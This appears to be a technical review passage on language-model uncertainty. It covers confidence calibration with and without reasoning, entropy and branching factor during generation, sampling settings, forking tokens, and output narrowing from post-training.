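Agreement between samples can still be informative after reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared vision-language models with and without a chain of thought, in 16 combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning improved the calibration of sampled agreement in all 16 but usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities. In one case, the calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 5 points to 20. A likely explanation is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, as the year settled the monarch's name in Bigelow and colleagues' example. The final tokens then have a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound, while separate samples can still reach different conclusions.

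More reasoning can also increase a model's confidence more than its accuracy. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports this for small models on problems designed to mislead, and warns that the result may not hold more widely.

Confidence also means something different before and after reasoning, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its confidence before an attempt should be 60%. After the attempt, its confidence should ideally be close to 100% if the answer is correct and close to zero if it is wrong. *CALIBER* therefore trains a model to give one estimate before reasoning, based on its success rate across attempts, and another afterwards, based on whether that particular answer is right.

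### Asking a model how sure it is

Asking a model for its confidence takes much less compute than sampling dozens of answers. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared the two approaches on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. For the sampling approach, they measured agreement as the share of 100 other samples that matched a given answer. For stated confidence, they tried ten prompts on some of the models and used the best one.

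| Measure of confidence | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, factual questions | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 samples | 4 points | 14 points | 84% |
| Token probability, whole response | 10 points | 29 points | 66% |
| Token probability, final answer only | 15 points | 45 points | 62% |
| Stated confidence | 14 points | 40 points | 64% |

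The last column gives the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Agreement was clearly the best measure on both kinds of question. The error on maths was low partly because the problems were easy. Most of the models solved more than 80% of them, which left little room for overconfidence.

Stated confidence is often too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Gemma 3 4B answered 16% of the questions in that test correctly. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 78 points, compared with 50 points for its token probabilities.

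Results for other models are better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, especially in reasoning models. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but underconfident on science questions that they answered well. Their stated confidence levels were also coarse, with models without reasoning giving a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

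Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answer's token probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence estimate. Token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt, while stated confidence did so 70% of the time. Depending on which text came before the answer, a researcher could therefore conclude that either measure is better for the same answers from the same models.

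Kim and Kang also gave models an answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better prompts don't reliably solve the problem, but combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

Zollo and colleagues developed a way to get some of the benefit of sampling with less computation. They ask a model each of 400 practice questions twice and record only whether the two answers agree. One pair of answers provides little information about a question, but by averaging over many questions, they can estimate how often the model repeats answers with a given token probability or given internal activations. The method then estimates the confidence of a new answer without further sampling.

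Applying this to token probabilities reduced the average calibration error from 20 points to 7 but didn't improve the ranking of answers. A version that used the model's activations had an error of 8 points and ranked answers correctly 69% of the time, still well below the 84% for 100 samples. Calibration is evidently easier to improve than the ability to tell which answers are wrong.

### Using the base model to correct the post-trained one

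Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so developers can use them to check the post-trained models' confidence. Tan and colleagues' method, which improved Llama 3.1 8B as described earlier, also reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA from 34 points to 11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 21 to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

Running a second model takes extra time and memory, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear transformation that approximates the base model's final internal activations from those of the post-trained model. Training it requires questions but not their correct answers. Across three model families and five datasets, the average calibration error was 29 points for stated confidence, 19 with the transformation, and 16 with the base model itself. Because such a simple transformation works, post-training seems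 to leave much of the information needed for calibration inside the model.

The transformation worked about as well on datasets it had not been trained on, but a standard correction that adjusts the temperature to fit known correct answers became about 9 points worse on a new dataset. An adjustment fitted on a dataset that a model usually answers correctly will leave it overconfident on datasets with many questions it gets wrong.

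Base-model correction has so far worked mainly on short factual answers, and it fails for reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues tried it on five Qwen3 models, using the base model's probabilities for the whole response. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 34% to 43% of the time, worse than guessing. Using agreement between samples to measure confidence gave 81% to 85% on the same models. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the base model's probabilities don't indicate whether the answer is right because long chains of thought differ too much from what the base model would write. The method also requires access to the base model's parameters, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

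### Calibrated errors and shared errors

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still be wrong often, and that its confidence prevents errors only if the system acts on it. Suppose a calibrated model has 90% confidence on 500 questions and 20% on another 500. Answering all of them gives 550 right answers and 450 wrong ones. Abstaining on the 20% questions gives 450 right and 50 wrong, so the system avoids 400 errors but loses 100 correct answers.

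Even complete agreement between samples doesn't show that an answer is true. A model that has learned a misconception could answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, with a semantic confidence of 100% and a semantic entropy of zero. These measures are better at detecting guesses that vary, which Li and Du call confabulation, such as the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for one birthday.

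Zollo and colleagues express this limit as an inequality. The calibration error of their estimates is at most the gap between the estimates and the true rate of agreement, plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. More practice questions reduce the first gap, but researchers can't measure the second without correct answers, however many samples they draw.

Consistency may even accompany some kinds of error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, after accounting for their scores on medical benchmarks. The paper measured consistency as agreement across related prompts, not across repeated samples of one prompt. The pattern appeared only in comparisons between models, and greater consistency on a concept within a single model didn't predict more mistakes about it.

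## How uncertainty grows or shrinks as the text gets longer

A response consists of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token changes the distribution for the next one. In some experiments, the next-token distribution widens as the text gets longer, and in others it narrows. Much of the difference probably comes from the rule the software uses to pick tokens.

### Temperature and truncation

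Unlike greedy decoding, temperature keeps the draw random but changes the odds. The software divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / (exp(u₁/T) + exp(u₂/T) + … + exp(uₖ/T))

Setting the temperature to T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose four tokens, A to D, have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing them by their total, 0.365, gives about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The entropy falls from 1.65 bits to 1.17. At a temperature of 2, the power is 1/2, and taking square roots raises the entropy to 1.89 bits. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

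Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether and rescales the rest. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p starts with the most probable token and adds others in order until their total probability reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
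| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Min-p with a fraction of 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every step. With k = 2, it keeps a poor alternative when one token has 99% of the probability, and it discards 48 good ones when 50 tokens are equally plausible. Top-p and min-p keep fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated and more when it is spread out.

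These settings can matter a lot for a base model. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B reason through 200 science and maths questions from MMLU and averaged its accuracy over 64 attempts.

| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | No truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| 1.0 | 72.0% | 63.5% |

At a temperature of 1, removing the least likely tenth of the distribution raised accuracy by 8.5 points. All four tests used the same model parameters, so the lost points came from randomly sampling poor tokens.

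### Error accumulation

A model is pretrained to predict each token from text that people wrote, but during generation it predicts from text that it partly wrote itself. Sampling an odd token creates a context unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are worse, so it becomes more likely to sample further odd tokens. Researchers call this error accumulation.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average entropy per token while it writes with its average cross-entropy loss per token on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. When the entropy is higher than the loss, the model's text tends to be incoherent, and when it is lower, the text tends to be repetitive. Like other kinds of calibration, entropy calibration doesn't guarantee quality, since a model that gave every token the same probability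 would be entropy calibrated but write gibberish.

Low error at each single step doesn't keep the two numbers together over a long text. According to a theorem that Braverman and colleagues proved in 2020, a model with a divergence of ε from the true distribution can have an entropy at step t that differs from its loss by as much as

ε + √(εt)

The second term grows with the square root of the length, so it is ten times as large at token 1,000 as at token 10. This is a worst case, and a model could stay well within it.

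Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), ranging from about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems. Each continuation began after 128 tokens of human text and ran for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers averaged the entropy at each position over 5,000 continuations and compared it with the loss at each position in human-written texts.

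As the text got longer, the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text kept rising above that loss. This entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

### Why more data helps so little

Cao and colleagues explain the difference between prose and code with a simple model of derailment. Training consists of counting m tokens drawn from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. When α is small, rare tokens make up a large share of the text. Generation then draws tokens at random from the training data. If it draws a singleton, a token that occurred exactly once in training, the text derails, and all later tokens come from a high-entropy distribution.

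If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a singleton, and one singleton is enough to derail a text, about 10% of texts will have derailed after 100 tokens and 63% after 1,000. Average entropy therefore rises with length, even though the model is no worse at later steps than at the start.

With more training data, many singletons become tokens that the model has seen twice or more, but new singletons also appear. In a large dataset, the chance of drawing one is proportional to

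m^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data cuts the chance from 0.1% to about 0.05%. If α is 1.1, the exponent is −0.09, and the same increase in data cuts it only to 0.08%. At that rate, more than half of the texts would still derail within 1,000 tokens.

The researchers estimated α from word frequencies in each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with those they measured. The measured exponents describe how the gap between entropy and loss changes with the number of parameters, assuming developers increase model size and data in proportion.

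| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the exponent averages about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. The predicted value for Wikipedia is best read as "near zero", because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and a distribution with α below 1 can't exist over an unlimited vocabulary.

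With an exponent of −0.10, dividing the gap by ten takes 10¹⁰ times as much data. Pretraining already uses trillions of tokens, so no realistic dataset could be large enough. With an exponent of −0.3, it takes about 2,000 times as much data, which is still a large increase but no longer an absurd one.

The match between theory and measurement rests on only three datasets. The theory also treats tokens as independent draws, whereas a real model can continue sensibly after a rare word. Cao and colleagues argue that ideas and situations in text have similarly long tails, so even a very large model will have seen many of them only once. The newer families' better results could come from their training data, since developers now often finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. Most of the developers haven't published enough detail to check this.

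### What it costs to lower the entropy

Chatbots can write long, coherent answers even if large models accumulate errors almost as fast as small ones. Cao and colleagues found that developers' usual remedies for these errors reduce entropy but also raise the loss on human text. When they lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, each step reduced entropy and raised the loss. The temperature that made entropy equal to loss was similar for small and large models. This may explain why people use about as much truncation with large models as with small ones, even though the large ones write better.

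The higher loss reflects reduced variety. A model can have a low loss on human text only if it gives reasonable probabilities to the many different things people write. Truncation is an extreme case. With k = 2 in the earlier example, tokens C and D have a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite whenever human text continues with one of them, which happens 20% of the time.

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions, had the same two effects as a lower temperature. In the largest models, it went too far, leaving entropy below the loss. It changed larger models more than smaller ones in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in the other families.

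In theory, a developer could correct the entropy without raising the loss by applying a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. This means raising the probability of every possible text to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which is impossible in practice because there are too many texts to add up. Applying the temperature at each token is a different operation, and it can even change the total entropy in the opposite direction.

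Raising the sampling temperature can lower the total entropy of a text. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with a probability of 0.51. The second is close to a coin toss after a 1, but 99% certain after a 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the total entropy from about 1.55 bits to 1.52, because the model chooses 1 first in 52% of cases instead of 60% and so reaches the uncertain second step less often. The effect is small in this example, but it could arise wherever an early token determines how uncertain the later ones are.

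Cao and colleagues propose a correction that makes a candidate token less likely if the text after it would have high entropy. If two tokens are equally probable but one usually leads to derailed text, the correction favours the other. Cao and colleagues prove that this method can calibrate entropy without increasing the loss if another model can accurately predict the future entropy. The method isn't yet practical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

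### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues measure uncertainty during generation with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. For a text of N tokens with a total entropy of H nats, it is

B = exp(H/N)

If the entropy is 0.69 nats (1 bit) at every step, the branching factor is 2, and ten steps give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, effective possibilities. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the entropy was 1.75 bits at the first step and 1.02 bits at the next. Their average corresponds to a branching factor of 2.6.

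An average can hide where the choices occur. A two-step sequence has a branching factor of 2 whether each step has two equally likely options or the first has four equally likely options and the second has only one. The number also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so comparing raw values across model families is not meaningful.

Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually fell as a response got longer. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt and measured the branching factor over every five tokens. They mainly used base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and writing about a topic while avoiding certain words. The branching factor started much lower in post-trained models, but it fell in base models too. Giving more information in the prompt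 changed where the branching factor started and how fast it fell, but it ended at about the same level.

The branching factor fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens with no topic. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's conditioning on its own earlier output. To test this, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then generally fell again as the model added its own text.

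Meaningful surprises had a similar effect. In one simulated task, a warehouse robot was carrying a fragile package. The model then received a message either that the robot had reached the next corridor as planned, or that a cart was blocking the corridor and the grip sensor had reported instability. Compared with the good news, both the bad news and a message of random characters raised the branching factor of the model's next step. The effect was largest in lightly post-trained models and sometimes almost disappeared in heavily post-trained ones.

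A model's uncertainty would narrow somewhat even if it read human text instead of its own. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that as a model reads more of a real document, it can predict a growing share of the next tokens almost perfectly. Names and topics recur, and the style becomes clear. The replacement experiment shows that surprising text reverses the narrowing, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model's own writing from the effect of having more ordinary context.

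### Why the two studies disagree

Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises during generation, while Yang and colleagues found that it usually falls. The branching factor is another way to express average entropy, so different definitions don't explain the disagreement.

| | Cao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature 1, full distribution | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
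| Models | Mostly base models | Base and post-trained models |
| Start of generation | After 128 tokens of human text | At the start of the response |
| Tasks | Articles, stories, code | Exam questions, news, stories, restricted writing, random strings |
| Comparison | Loss on human text | Earlier positions in the response |

The choice of models can't be the main reason, because both studies included the base version of Llama 3 70B. The choice of tasks can't fully explain it either, since both studies included stories.

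Sampling is the most likely explanation. Top-p with p = 0.9 removes up to 10% of the probability at each step, and this is where the odd tokens are. If a model draws from that part of the distribution 5% of the time, a text of 1,000 tokens will contain about 50 such draws, all of which top-p would prevent. Yang and colleagues' results show that these draws reduce accuracy, since truncation at a temperature of 1 gained a base model 8.5 points. Truncation also lowers the measured entropy directly, from 1.65 bits to 1.43 in the A-to-D example, because the calculation leaves out the removed tokens. But that would lower the whole curve, and wouldn't by itself turn a rise into a fall.

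Where the model starts probably also matters. A response can open in many ways, and much of the early drop in uncertainty may come from settling on one. Cao and colleagues' models started generating after 128 tokens of human text, which had already set the subject and style.

The two results are compatible if surprising tokens widen the distribution and ordinary ones narrow it. Sampling from the full distribution keeps adding surprising tokens, while top-p sampling lets the narrowing continue. This explanation fits the replacement experiment, but testing it properly would require running the same models on the same prompts with and without truncation.

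It is unclear whether a text can recover once it derails. In Cao and colleagues' simple model, a text never recovers from a singleton. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models recovered from as many as 60 random tokens, at least as measured by entropy. They may have returned to sensible text, or they may have started repeating themselves, which also lowers entropy. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the loss on human text hardly changes with position, so a steep fall in the branching factor could mean that a model's text is becoming more predictable than human writing.

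Both studies also used fairly short texts, whereas current reasoning models often write far more than 1,000 tokens. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether longer outputs stay informative or become redundant.

### Most steps are nearly certain

Average entropy also hides large differences between neighbouring tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3 8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them, so the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is just under the entropy of a fair coin toss.

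The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The highest-entropy tokens included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", while Bigelow and colleagues use the same term for tokens that change the final answer.

A small share of uncertain steps is enough to produce enormous variety. If 80% of the steps in a text are certain and 20% are coin tosses, the branching factor is only 1.15, but a 1,000-token text contains 200 coin tosses and has 2²⁰⁰ possible results.

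To test whether the uncertain tokens matter more, Wang and colleagues used one temperature for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature for the uncertain tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the uncertain tokens gave much better results than raising it for the others, which could turn the output into nonsense. Randomness seems to help where there are several good continuations and hurt where there is only one. This also helps explain why truncation works well for base models. It removes almost everything except the correct token when the model is nearly certain, but leaves several options when the model is unsure.

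But the experiment changed the temperature of a fifth of the tokens at once, so it can't show how many of them individually affect the answer.

### Finding forks by resampling

Bigelow and colleagues measure the effect of each token directly by completing a response 30 times from each likely alternative token. A second model extracts the final answer from every completion. The researchers weight the answers by the probabilities of the tokens and completions that led to them, which gives a distribution of final answers for each position.

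Suppose the model must choose between two tokens. Token A has a probability of 0.7, and 90% of the completions after it give answer X. Token B has a probability of 0.3, and 10% of its completions give X. If all completions have equal weight, the chance of X before the choice is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Once the model has drawn token A, the chance jumps to 90%. The method searches for such abrupt jumps along the response.

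A second analysis looks for forks that the original response didn't take. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of all alternative tokens that would greatly change the distribution of answers, for example from 50–50 to more than 92–8. It then calculates the chance that a response would avoid all of them. This chance averaged 13% for MMLU questions and 18% for GSM8K maths problems. Even for the coin-tracking puzzles, where the first analysis found no abrupt shifts, it was only 20%. Small risks add up over a long text. With a 1% risk at each of 200 tokens, the chance of avoiding them all is 13%.

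Sampling 30 completions gives only a rough estimate of the distribution of answers. If half of all possible completions lead to answer X, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The estimated distribution can therefore jump from one token to the next even when the true distribution hasn't changed.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this movement is real, generating 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions. With 200 completions per alternative, and up to 1,000 for a few questions, most of the movement disappeared. The distribution of answers stayed steady or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at only a few points. The remaining noise shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of completions, as expected if it comes only from sampling.

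This finding reduces the computation the method needs. If the distribution hardly changes between forks, the researchers can pool completions from neighbouring positions. They first locate the abrupt changes and then average the results between them. With 30 completions at every fourth token, the smoothed estimate was as accurate as an unsmoothed one with about 100. Combining smoothing with wider spacing reduced the total computation to about an eighth, with only a small increase in error.

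Testing fewer tokens saves the least work near forks, where precision matters most. Testing only every sixteenth token more than doubled the error there compared with testing every fourth, and at the largest forks smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data. Both models were small and the questions were multiple choice, so we don't know how sparse forks are in long reasoning or open-ended writing.

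Yang and colleagues also restarted a small reasoning model's responses at the 25th and 200th tokens. They report that accuracy fell, more sharply at the 200th, and recommend branching early. This result is hard to interpret because, by the chain rule, a fresh continuation of a model's own text has the same distribution as the original continuation, so average accuracy shouldn't change. The drop must depend on some other detail of the test, such as which responses the researchers restarted or how they combined the answers.

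### Forks and choices of wording

Measuring a token's entropy takes much less computation than measuring its effect on the answer, but many high-entropy tokens affect only the wording, as in the earlier choice between "company" and "company's". In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many high-entropy tokens have a role in planning. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in the remaining phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token.

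Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest mainly reflected different ways to phrase a step or carry out a calculation. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also found formula fragments such as "frac" and "sqrt" among the high-entropy tokens, alongside words like "However". A model may be unsure which part of an expression to write first, even if every order leads to the same result.

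These findings show that a token's entropy is a poor measure of its importance. They don't show that fewer than 10% of uncertain tokens are forks, because a token can decide the answer without being part of a plan. In the physics question that Bigelow and colleagues tested, for example, the fork was the first digit of a number, which a list of planning phrases would miss.

Forks can also occur where entropy is low. If one token has a probability of 95% and its only alternative 5%, the entropy is 0.20 nats, far below the 0.672 cutoff for the top fifth of tokens in the AIME solutions. The alternative could still lead to a different answer in one run out of 20, and only resampling would reveal it.

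## How training after pretraining narrows the outputs

When asked to pick a random weekday, Qwen3 answers Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*. When Gemma 3 names cities, four cities make up 75% of its answers. Researchers call this mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value. Most of the narrowing comes from post-training, whose objectives differ from pretraining's goal of matching the frequencies in the data.

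### What each objective rewards

In the earlier example, A follows the prefix 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it also teaches a model to match frequencies, but those of the answers chosen for fine-tuning. If the people or models who write those answers pick A 90% of the time and B 10%, the model's probabilities for A, B and C move towards 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

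The reinforcement learning objective has no term for matching frequencies. Suppose answer A gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. A model that gives A a probability of 0.98, which did badly under the pretraining loss, now gets an average reward of 0.98, while a model that gives A a probability of 0.60 gets only 0.60. A model that always answers A gets the maximum reward.

A model can also lose B when B is just as good as A. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a simplified model that chooses a whole answer in one softmax draw. As training raises the average reward, the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

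d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Suppose A and B each earn 1 and C earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. But A is twice as probable, so training raises its logit twice as fast, at a rate of 0.06 compared with 0.03. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has about 79% and B 20%. When C reaches 0.1%, A has 91% and B 9%, and in the limit only A remains.

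Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but the formula has an exception. If A, B and C all received a reward of 1, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would change only through random drift.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a weight β. The best distribution is then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability for answer y and r is the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio under this formula, so A and B would stay at 2 to 1. Small differences in reward, however, become enormous differences in probability. If β is 0.001 and B's reward is 0.01 higher than A's, B goes from half as probable as A to about 11,000 times as probable.

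The same formula describes preference training, with r as a measure of how much people like an answer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people tend to like typical text and that the reward therefore includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of p₀. The best distribution then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5.

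| Training objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Imitate answers that are 90% A and 10% B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Satisfy a taste for typical text, with α = β and equally good answers | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Reward A and B equally, with a small β | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Reward A and B equally, with no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward A only, with no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

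Zhang and colleagues tested whether people prefer typical text using 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find a response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. We can't tell from these values how much a real model's outputs would narrow, because they use average probability per token and the effect also depends on β. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, so the raters may partly have preferred better writing.

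A preference for typical text can't explain all of the narrowing either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3 70B, an open model with a published version from each stage of post-training. The base model scored 45% on a scale where 100% means the poems are completely dissimilar. The score fell to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO, so the larger drop came before any preference training.

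### The size of the effect

Yang and colleagues found that post-training divides the branching factor by 2 to 5 over a whole response. At the first few positions, it can fall from 12 to 1.2, which leaves little more than one plausible token per step. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

Sampling settings have less effect when the distribution is narrow. In Yang and colleagues' test of temperature and truncation, the base Llama 3 70B lost 14.5 points of accuracy between the strictest settings and the loosest. The post-trained version lost only 2.6, falling from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost more than that even after post-training, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

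Much of the narrowing may come from how a response begins. Yang and colleagues had the base Llama 3 70B write answers, with a small post-trained model supplying the next word whenever the base model's most probable token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. They conclude that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model had already learned. The test may overstate the opening's effect because it replaced words where the base model was least certain.

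The training stage that narrows outputs most differs from model to model. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42%, and DPO reduced it by 21%. For the 13B version, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 15% and DPO reduced it by 26%. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on which method causes the narrowing, and even on the direction of the effect.

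### The Olmo 3 study

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, investigated the stages with 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. All of them descend from one base model, along three lines:

- Think learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
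- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning, using the average distance between numerical representations of the texts. The average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model.

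| Change in semantic diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Remaining | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, perhaps partly because training changed them so little. On the GSM8K maths problems, they answered 50–61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The amount of diversity kept also depended on the type of reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, while models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

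Think's stories became more similar in meaning even as their wording became more varied. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning block so that the models answered immediately. Diversity rose slightly on stories and on a test of following instructions and hardly changed elsewhere, but accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and that no change to how the model is run can fix it alone. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because they tested only one such change.

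### Removing errors or losing good answers

A model's responses become less varied when it makes fewer mistakes, and that loss of variety is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 responses and once among only the correct ones. Suppose the average distance between responses falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all responses, and from 0.22 to 0.10 among the correct ones. Then 0.12 of the total drop of 0.20, or 60%, is narrowing among correct answers, and the other 40% comes from removing errors.

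Among correct answers, 83% of the drop remained for following instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another, HumanEval. The HumanEval result depends on the measure, though. When the researchers compared the structure of the programs instead of their general meaning, Think's correct solutions were very similar.

Narrower outputs can reduce the benefit of sampling many answers. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from majority voting, and the other gained 7.

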